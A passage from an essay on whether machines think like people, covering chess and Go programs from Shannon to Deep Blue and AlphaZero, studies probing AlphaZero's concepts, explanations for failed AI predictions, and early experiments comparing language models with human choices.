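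People play more like type B programs. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud as they chose a move. In the case Shannon reports, the master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all, and looked at most nine half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Shannon thought masters could be so selective because they knew hundreds or thousands of standard situations and could recognise when a new position resembled one.

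Although Shannon preferred type B, he didn't think engineers should design a chess program "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so he expected a good program to rely more on brute calculation than people do. This early prediction about how a machine would think was correct.

Shannon underestimated how far brute calculation could go. The Chess Programming Wiki's page *Claude Shannon* says type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. The most important of these algorithms, alpha-beta, skips many positions without changing the move the machine chooses. In Shannon's example, suppose the machine has already found that White's first option is worth +1. If it then finds a reply to the second option worth −7, it can reject that option without checking Black's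 other replies. In the best case, searching six half-moves ahead takes about 54,000 evaluations instead of 729 million.

Newell and Simon were among several people who invented alpha-beta independently, as the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon* notes. So two of the people who hoped that chess would reveal the core of human thought also helped to make the less human method work. (Richard Sutton later drew a general lesson about AI research from cases like this.)

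### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in a 2002 paper. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips and typically examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. It usually looked about 12 half-moves ahead, and much further when the moves were forcing. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings.

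At 200 million positions a second, a machine can examine 36 billion in three minutes, or about 800 million for every position that de Groot's master considered. This comparison is a little unfair, because thinking aloud reveals only what a player notices, and a master's brain presumably does a lot of unconscious work to recognise promising moves. But the machine still chooses its moves in a very different way. Deep Blue's evaluation function used human concepts, such as the safety of the king, because people had put them there.

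Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or do anything else except play chess, so Hofstadter's guess was wrong. He had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought. He still regarded Kasparov as a deep thinker, but had realised that one could play chess without deep thinking.

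Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim was also wrong if it was about every successful chess machine. Deep Blue's designers had to solve many hard problems, but few people thought afterwards that their work had explained human intelligence. Chess may be a good place to study human thinking, with de Groot's experiments as a good example, and a defender could say that Newell, Shaw and Simon meant only that. But this gives no reason to expect a strong machine to think as we do.

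### Finding a mind behind the moves

Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. Near the end, Deep Blue moved a rook for no obvious reason and resigned a move later. When Kasparov and his assistants looked for the reason, they found that a more natural move would have lost to checkmate some 20 moves later, and they concluded that Deep Blue must have seen this.

Campbell later gave a different explanation to Nate Silver, who reported it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). A fault had prevented the program from selecting a move, so it fell back on a safety mechanism and picked one at random. Kasparov's team had found a good reason for this random move.

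People made a different kind of mistake about the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played quiet moves that left Kasparov with almost no counterplay. This looked so much like a strong human player's judgement that Kasparov suspected a person was helping the machine. IBM denied it, and nobody has produced good evidence of cheating.

Shannon explained in 1950 how a chess machine's settings could determine its style of play. If its designers give a high value to small weaknesses in a position, it will play in a "positional" style, and if they make it examine forcing moves more deeply, it will attack more often. An observer may interpret these styles as caution or aggression, although they result from a few numbers in the program.

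Treating a chess program as a rational player, as Dennett described, usually works well. But doing so made it hard for even Kasparov, the best player in the world, to recognise the one move that was random. If he could make this mistake in chess, we should be careful when we infer how a machine thinks from impressive behaviour in areas we understand less well.

### Learning from people, then without them

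Deep Blue's method was much less useful for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six half-moves ahead involves more than 300,000 times as many possibilities as in chess. An evaluation function is also hard to write for Go, because all the stones are alike and their value depends on patterns across the whole board. People often said that a strong Go program would need something more like human intuition.

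They were partly right. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks to evaluate positions and select moves to examine. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in human games, then improved it by having it play against itself.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person playing it at about one in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. The move shows that a system can begin by imitating people, as language models do, and still learn to prefer choices that hardly any person would make.

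DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) explain how it works in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters are random at first, so the probabilities are useless.

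A search then improves on the network's initial move probabilities. AlphaZero repeatedly follows a line of possible moves, favouring those that the network rates as probable or that have led to good positions so far, and uses the network to evaluate the position it reaches. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it works well and tries it in 560 of its 800 attempts. Training then moves the network's probability for that move closer to 70%. It also moves the network's estimate of who will win towards the actual result of the game. The improved network plays more games against itself, which provide the next set of training examples.

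Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation function based on its results, but he thought the methods he knew of weren't practical. AlphaZero is also closer than Deep Blue to the type B program he preferred, since its network directs the search towards a few promising moves. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program it beat, examined about 60 million.

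| Player | Positions considered for one move | Which moves it examines | Where its knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's chess master | 44 | A few promising ones | Other people and experience |
| Deep Blue | Up to about 36 billion in three minutes | Almost all, with forcing moves examined further | Engineers and grandmasters |
| AlphaZero | About 11 million in three minutes | Mostly those its network favours | Games against itself |

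AlphaZero still searches an enormous number of positions by human standards, but it searches more selectively than Deep Blue did. In that respect its method is more like a person's, even though Deep Blue got its knowledge from people and AlphaZero did not. The source of a machine's knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whether its method resembles ours.

### Human concepts without human games

McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether AlphaZero had learned any of the concepts that people use in chess. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position, from simple ones, such as whether a player still had both bishops, to more complex ones, such as how safe the king was. Some of the concepts were parts of Stockfish's evaluation function, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

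They then gave the positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded its internal activity. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of the activity, called a linear probe, that would predict the concept's value. They tested the probes on 30,000 positions that they hadn't used to find the weights, and repeated the process for different layers of the network and stages of its training.

The probes could easily predict many of the concepts from the trained network's activity, including whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. They usually did badly when given the board position itself or the untrained network's activity, so their success depended on something the network had learned. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly.

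The network's values for the pieces also came to resemble those people use. The researchers predicted its estimate of who would win from the number of pieces each side had, and the piece values they obtained approached the usual ones after about 128,000 training steps. Measures of king safety and of how freely the pieces could move became important later than the count of pieces. Kramnik found a similar order, before seeing these results, when he studied games between versions from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 often lost pieces in bad exchanges, while later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the king.

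These similarities probably come from the game itself. A queen can reach more squares than a pawn, so valuing queens more highly helps any player win, whether the player learns this from a book or from losing millions of games. This is good evidence that people and machines can arrive at the same concepts because they face the same problem.

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also developed differently from that of human players. White has 20 possible first moves. At the start of training, AlphaZero gave them all about the same probability, and by the end its preferences were about as varied as an even choice among seven. Human players' first moves became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, their choice was barely more varied than always making the same move, but by the end of the twentieth century it was as varied as an even choice among nearly four.

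Different training runs of AlphaZero also came to favor different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and two others gave the other reply a probability of at least 89%, even though the designers, rules and training method were the same each time. Learning to win at chess made AlphaZero value queens more than pawns, but it did not determine which of these two replies AlphaZero favored.

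The researchers did not test whether the network uses these concepts to choose its moves. The match with human concepts was also incomplete. Late in training, the probes for Stockfish's measures of material and threats became less accurate, perhaps because AlphaZero had found better ways to judge both. McGrath and colleagues were mostly looking for concepts that people already had, so they could easily have missed one unique to AlphaZero.

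### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, went looking for concepts that people didn't have. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something difficult. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity such that

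$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*, where *z*<sup>+</sup> is the activity in the chosen line and *z*<sup>−</sup> is the activity in a rejected one. In other words, the chosen line always has at least as much of whatever *v* stands for. (When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) They preferred the simplest direction, the one that used as little of the network's activity as possible.

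This produced many candidates, and a lot of them were familiar or were useful in only one position. The researchers therefore required that a concept be teachable. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Requiring such a student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

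They also checked that each concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. They tried to reconstruct the direction *v* from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity on grandmasters' games. If the reconstruction from the grandmasters' games was as good or better, they discarded the concept. "New" therefore means that the concept was less well represented in a sample of human games, so some player may have thought of it before.

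Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the results. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
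| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was very small. They also point out that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule this out. The experiment with the student network did include such a comparison, and the network learned much more from puzzles about a particular concept than from random positions.

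In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn's advance.

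Every part of this plan is familiar to chess players, who often provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice queens, but AlphaZero combined the parts in a new way. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that people learn general rules, such as getting the king to safety early, and that these rules affect which ideas they consider relevant. Nobody taught AlphaZero such rules. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but decided against it, which suggests that they could understand the move but gave its advantages less weight.

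I think this is weaker evidence of an alien way of thinking than the phrase "superhuman knowledge" suggests. But the study selected concepts that a student could learn from examples, so we can't use it to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could be learned this way. Some of what the researchers discarded, or never found because it didn't correspond to a single direction, might be much harder for us to understand.

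### Why a board game can't settle the question

Deep Blue refutes the claim that a machine *must* think like a person to beat the world chess champion, but it doesn't show that machines will usually think differently from us. AlphaZero was stronger and in some ways more like us. We might conclude that machines succeed by brute calculation with concepts borrowed from people if we had only Deep Blue, or by learning concepts for themselves, many of which people already had, if we had only AlphaZero.

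Chess and Go are also unusually suitable for both methods. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a result that nobody disputes. A machine can work out what would happen after any sequence of moves, and play millions of games against itself to find out which moves work. Running a school or comforting a friend has no fixed list of legal moves, and people disagree about what would count as winning. Even Go was too complex for the methods that worked in chess. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, is quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki as observing that chess programs relied on the limited number of possible moves at each turn.

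McCarthy also complained that people had turned chess into a sport for computers. He compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies to race them. If the purpose is to win, engineers will use whatever method wins, and a program that plays worse but thinks more like a person will attract little interest. So the history of chess programs partly reflects their builders' goals.

Chess and Go provide almost no evidence about what a machine would want. Designers gave Deep Blue and AlphaZero the aim of winning, and neither system could pursue anything else. The concepts in the studies were about the board, where the rules strongly favour some ways of seeing a position over others. It is much less clear that a machine would have to develop our concept of fairness to do its job well.

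Hofstadter guessed wrong about chess, but some other task might require general intelligence. Talking about poetry could have seemed a better candidate. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could discuss poems at length but often tried to make illegal moves at chess.

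## Why predictions about new machines go wrong

A person who could beat everyone at chess could almost certainly hold a conversation too, so it was natural for Hofstadter to expect the same of a machine. AI researchers and their critics have proposed several explanations for why such expectations turn out wrong. These came mostly from looking back at failures, and some have much better support than others.

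### Reasoning from something familiar

People have to reason about a kind of machine they have never seen from something they know. Newspapers in the 1940s compared computers to brains, and Howard Aiken compared them to the calculating machines that scientists and department stores already used. Both comparisons were partly right. People went wrong when they carried over features without checking, such as a brain's ability to think or a calculating machine's fixed purpose.

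In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon wrote that we base predictions on past trends, so we predict faster trains and dismiss aeroplanes as too fanciful. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) finds a similar habit in science fiction. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a woman.

But Shannon's correct guess about how pattern-recognising machines would be organised also came from something familiar, the brain. Giving up comparisons would probably make us worse at prediction, because we use them to judge what limits to expect. Brooks imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have nothing to compare it with. Newton might suppose it would run forever without charging, or could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake when they imagine a future AI so unlike anything we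 know that they put no limits on its power.

These examples show that people reason from familiar things, but we can't use them to estimate how often this is misleading, because people rarely collect the comparisons that worked.

### Moravec's paradox

Early AI researchers ignored perception because it seemed easy, according to Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). As an example, Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon's claim that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, which he gave as the time it takes to recognise your mother. People find it harder to prove theorems than to recognise their mothers, but Simon's own program proved theorems in the 1950s. Machines couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people can until the 2010s, as Erdil notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024).

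The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because seeing and moving rely on about a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are so good at the older skills that we don't notice how difficult they are.

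People now call this *Moravec's paradox* and often repeat it as a fact. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers have instead relied on the tasks they find interesting, which are mostly in two of these four groups:

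| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices or hit songs |

Suppose tasks fall into four groups, according to whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, with 100 tasks in each group. A task's difficulty for people then doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But suppose researchers discuss all the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and only ten from each of the remaining groups. Of the 110 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 100, or 91%, will be hard for machines. The paradox will seem to hold only because of which tasks they chose.

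Narayanan's argument shows that the paradox could be an illusion, but he hasn't sampled the tasks either. Even if he is right, it is a mistake to assume that what is hard for people will be hard for machines. That assumption fails if the two kinds of difficulty are merely unrelated, as they are in this example.

Erdil defends a modified version of the paradox. Basic communication is an old skill, but computers exchange information much faster than we do, so a skill's age can't be the only thing that makes it hard to automate. He proposes that a skill is hard to automate if it is old and natural selection also strongly favored improvements in it. Evolution couldn't have stored such skills directly in our genes, because the brain's connections hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome. He thinks evolution instead improved the brain's design and the way it learns. Almost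 everyone then becomes good at these skills, and they seem easy because the best people aren't much better at them than the rest of us.

In December 2024, Erdil used this theory to predict that AI would take over much of the abstract work in mathematics, science and software before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. The prediction looks correct so far. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad seven months later, and in October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that really good coding agents had already arrived.

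But the paradox has also misled people about which skills would stay difficult. Computer vision was a standard example until it improved dramatically around 2012, and Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that improvement before Moravec's book appeared. The year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Machines had been bad at both skills for decades, but that was poor evidence of how much longer they would be bad at them.

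### First successes that lead nowhere

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network invented by Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* called it the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a narrow range of problems.

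The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that a continuous path leads from our current programs to AI, so that any improvement in them brings us closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A method can work on a small problem for reasons that don't apply to a large one. For example, checking every possibility can work on a small problem but soon becomes impossible as the problem grows, as it does in chess. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he visited in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers had found that their methods often failed on larger problems.

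The fallacy is much harder to recognise at the time. The monkey is a convincing example because we already know that trees don't reach the moon. The networks now used for vision, speech and writing are descendants of the perceptron, so "embryo" wasn't a bad word for it. One of Mitchell's examples of the fallacy was a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". That description looks more reasonable now than in 2021, because larger models of the same kind turned out to have a much wider range of abilities.

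Dreyfus was himself partly right and partly wrong about AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that human experts mostly don't follow rules. They recognise what matters in a situation by drawing on a background of experience, which he thought nobody could capture in explicit symbols. Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. The expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from rules that human experts supplied, failed in much the way Dreyfus would have expected. Mitchell explains that the experts relied on common sense they weren't aware of and so couldn't write down.

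Dreyfus had also mocked the chess programs of the time, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had not said computers would never play chess. This was a fair reply, and the game had little to do with his main argument.

Dreyfus's more serious mistake was that he often described real limits of one programming method as limits of the machine. He wrote that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser points out, he meant a computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules. Digital computers now run neural networks that learn a great deal nobody could have written down as rules.

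### Naming a program after what you hope it does

If a programmer calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", both the programmer and other people may believe that the program understands. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names *wishful mnemonics*. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether you could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. McDermott admitted making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Ireson-Paine notes in a summary with the same title.

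Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from 1957, was less general than its name suggested. It could solve puzzles and prove theorems in logic, but only after someone had described the problem in a suitable form, which is often the hard part. Mitchell finds the same problem with the names of tests. When a program beat people's average score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The test covered only a narrow part of reading, and programs could often find the answer from statistical patterns in the text.

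Ordinary words such as "learn" can also mislead us. Brooks calls these *suitcase words*, Minsky's term for words that contain many meanings. People learn to use chopsticks, learn a tune and learn their way around a city, probably by different mechanisms. When we hear that a machine has "learned" something, we tend to imagine that it learned as a person would and can use what it learned as flexibly as a person could.

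The headlines show that people repeat these words, but McDermott and Mitchell don't measure how much the words change anyone's forecasts. Researchers could measure this by describing the same program to two groups, using mental words for only one group, and asking both what the program will be able to do in five years.

Avoiding mental words altogether also carries a risk. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes Mitchell's view that analogies are central to intelligence, although they often lead us to attribute too much to AI. If part of a network works as a human concept does, calling it G0034 will hide a similarity we want to know about.

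### Judging competence from one performance

Brooks gives two examples of how easily we judge a person's general competence from one performance. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you good directions, you might also ask them how to pay for the bus. If a hardware store employee sends you to the garden tools when you ask for an electrical fitting, you will ask someone else about bathroom fixtures.

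We often misjudge machines by assuming, as we would with a person, that success at one task implies related abilities. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, and that you can't eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the right caption but couldn't answer questions about such things. IBM's Watson also seemed broadly capable when it beat champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it was a disappointment when IBM tried to use it in medicine. Narayanan counts it among the systems that did very well in narrow demonstrations but failed in less predictable settings.

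One explanation is that people see a machine do one task and infer that it can do a second. This is probably the best supported explanation, because we can check the inference directly by giving the machine the second task. The inference works for people because most of us acquire our abilities in similar ways, so someone who has one usually has the others. Applying it to a machine assumes that the machine does the first task the way a person would.

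The same assumption can make us underestimate a machine. Someone who sees a language model miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it can't do mathematics, just as we give up on the employee who sends us to the garden tools. Brooks himself wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student who had taken a month of classes, and that we were a long way from programs that could improve AI systems. He was right about the machines he had seen, but programs improved at this much faster than a reader of his essay would have expected.

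### Intelligence without a body

Mitchell describes four fallacies that make people too confident about AI. The first-step fallacy is treating progress on a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. Another is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. People also describe programs with words for human abilities, which Mitchell calls "wishful mnemonics", and they assume that intelligence is all in the brain.

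Some researchers have predicted human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. Mitchell objects that this leaves out the body. Studies in psychology and linguistics suggest that many of our abstract concepts depend on physical experience, as when we describe affection as warmth. She also argues that human intelligence is closely connected with emotions, desires and a sense of self. She therefore doubts that a machine could be superintelligent without humanlike common sense, and rejects Bostrom's example of a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

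This is the least convincing of the four, at least as a claim about every possible machine. The evidence concerns people, and a trait that is essential to human intelligence may not be essential to all intelligence. Language models can discuss many subjects without having bodies, though they learned to from people who have them. Mitchell uses the word "fallacy," but she concludes only that it is not at all clear whether we can separate these traits.

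### Assuming that the current method will last

Forecasters can get a machine's arrival date wrong and still be right about how it will think. But if engineers change the method used to build it, its concepts and errors will probably change too. This makes it especially risky to assume that future machines will just be better versions of current ones. Forecasters can easily make that assumption because they can't study a method that doesn't exist yet.

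In the 1980s, enthusiasts for expert systems imagined that medical specialists would pool their knowledge in a program that could diagnose illnesses better than any doctor. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article that describes this hope. Someone who extrapolated from expert systems would have expected future AI to be narrow, follow explicit rules and be able to list the rules it had used, but language models differ in all three respects.

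Trends can end suddenly. Brooks noticed that the memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPod in 2017 had 128. Customers could already carry all their music, so they had little reason to pay for more memory.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress eventually slows, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes these programs. He thinks the two most important general methods are search and learning.

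Suppose building expert knowledge into a program improves it as much as ten times as much computation would, and the cost of computation halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same money buys only 2.8 times as much computation, so adding the knowledge is the better choice. After seven years, it buys 11 times as much, and a simpler program can do as well without the knowledge. Researchers could in principle run both programs with more computation, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to make a program more complicated and less able to benefit from the extra computation.

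His examples include chess, Go and a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants who used statistical methods and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and neural networks later did much better by learning what to look for.

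Sutton chose these examples himself, and general methods often contain some human knowledge. Deep Blue's team set thousands of values by hand, and vision networks are structured to suit images, where objects look much the same wherever they appear. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. The study is good evidence that researchers moved towards general methods, but weaker evidence that they needed to do so.

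The bitter lesson also doesn't imply that successful machines will think unlike people. Sutton says we should stop building in "how we think we think", which may be quite different from how we do think. A chess master can't explain how a good move comes to mind, so a program based on the master's explanations will leave out much of what the master does. Sutton wants machines that can discover things as we can, and such machines might discover some of our methods.

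### Do language models fit the bitter lesson?

Language models use enormous amounts of computation, and nobody programs the rules of grammar into them. But they learn from text that is full of human knowledge. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton accepted both points. He expects that the models will reach the limits of the available text, and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. Language models would then be another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

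Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience, because a model that has imitated people will sometimes solve a hard problem, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Sutton agreed that one can start with human knowledge in principle, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly because researchers become committed to that approach. When Patel mentioned the models' success at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

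AlphaGo and AlphaZero support Sutton's view, since DeepMind began with human games and got a stronger system when it stopped using them. But Rogers (2026), who works on language processing, argues that games are a poor comparison. A program can generate any number of Go games, and the rules determine who wins. It can also generate more examples of how to summarise a text, but it can't make up the facts in the summaries or the ways people use language. She thinks a system will always depend on people when human knowledge is a large part of what we want it to model.

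Rogers's argument is strong for language and for facts about people, but weaker for subjects such as chemistry, where a system could learn from experiments. The explanation for the bitter lesson also applies less clearly to language models than to expert systems. An engineer has to write every new rule for an expert system, but a language model can acquire more human knowledge just by processing more text, until the text runs out. So language models may take longer to be overtaken than methods based on human knowledge usually do.

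If Sutton is right, arguments that AI will resemble us because it learns from our writing may apply to only one period in AI's history. Sutton thinks children and other animals learn mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, and he told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Oak Lab, which he has since co-founded, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Such an agent might have fewer human concepts than a language model but learn more like we do.

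### Bias and uncertainty

Even if forecasters have made large errors, it doesn't follow that we should expect things to happen later than they say. Errors can be large because they are mostly in one direction, which is bias, or because they are widely scattered. If *e* is the difference between a forecast and the true value,

$$\text{average of } e^2 = (\text{average of } e)^2 + \text{variance of } e.$$

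To know whether a correction to forecasts will help, we need to know the direction of the errors as well as their size. Suppose a machine will arrive in 40 years. In one group, every forecaster predicts 20 years. In another, half predict 20 and half predict 60. The average squared error is 400 in both groups. Adding 20 years to every forecast makes the first group exactly right but doubles the second group's average squared error to 800.

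Simon and Minsky overestimated how quickly AI would progress, but forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated it. One reason for the change may be that people react to earlier mistakes. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had failed. When Mitchell received her PhD in 1990, people advised her not to put the words "artificial intelligence" on job applications.

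Brooks relies on the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS, which the US military built to aim bombs and nearly cancelled several times. It now guides planes and helps synchronise electricity grids. The saying is hard to use for prediction because it doesn't specify when the short run ends, and Brooks acknowledges that an optimist and a pessimist can each find support in it.

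The evidence for a consistent bias is somewhat better for predictions about how machines think. People who take a mental word literally, or judge a machine's competence as they would a person's, expect the machine to be more like us than it is. But people have also made the opposite mistake, such as assuming that a computer could never be more than a fast calculator. Most of the examples also come from machines that didn't learn from human writing, so a correction based on Deep Blue or Watson could be too large for a language model.

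### Hindsight and selective quotation

Mitchell presents Claude Shannon as an early optimist, quoting him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something not too far from the robots of science fiction to come out of the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. But when Muehlhauser read Shannon's contribution to a panel discussion from the same year and an article from 1963, he got the impression that Shannon did not expect human-level AI within the next few decades. In the article, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than us were a long way in the future, if we ever had to face them.

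Shannon may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a robot could be impressive without being as intelligent as a person. Either way, writers can use him as an example of early optimism or of early good sense, depending on which of his statements they quote.

Knowing what happened also makes past mistakes look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the ending they had heard as more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. We know that Simon's forecasts failed and that Dreyfus's criticisms were largely right, so we probably overestimate how easily we could have chosen between them in 1965.

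Muehlhauser tried to allow for hindsight by asking what he would have believed at the time. He guesses that he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to Shannon's caution. He admits he can never know how Dreyfus's report would have seemed to him without knowledge of the next 50 years.

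The explanations for failed predictions have the same weakness. Suppose 60% of failed forecasts treated an early success as a first step towards something much bigger. That would be evidence against such reasoning only if a smaller share of successful forecasts did the same. Brooks and Mitchell started from predictions they considered mistaken and looked for the reasoning behind them, so they can't tell us how often the same reasoning leads to the right answer.

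## What experiments comparing models with people show

Researchers can choose tasks in advance instead of starting from known failures, give the same tasks to models and people, and record every answer. They have now done this with hundreds of tasks and found both close resemblances and large differences.

### Predicting what people choose

Centaur is the best-known attempt to make a language model behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what happened next. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the button presses.

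Many of the experiments were about learning from rewards. In a typical one, you choose repeatedly between two slot machines, deciding when to stick with the one that has paid better and when to find out more about the other.

The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. They scored it with the penalty used in pretraining, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so a lower penalty is better. They also scored the original Llama and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

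| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
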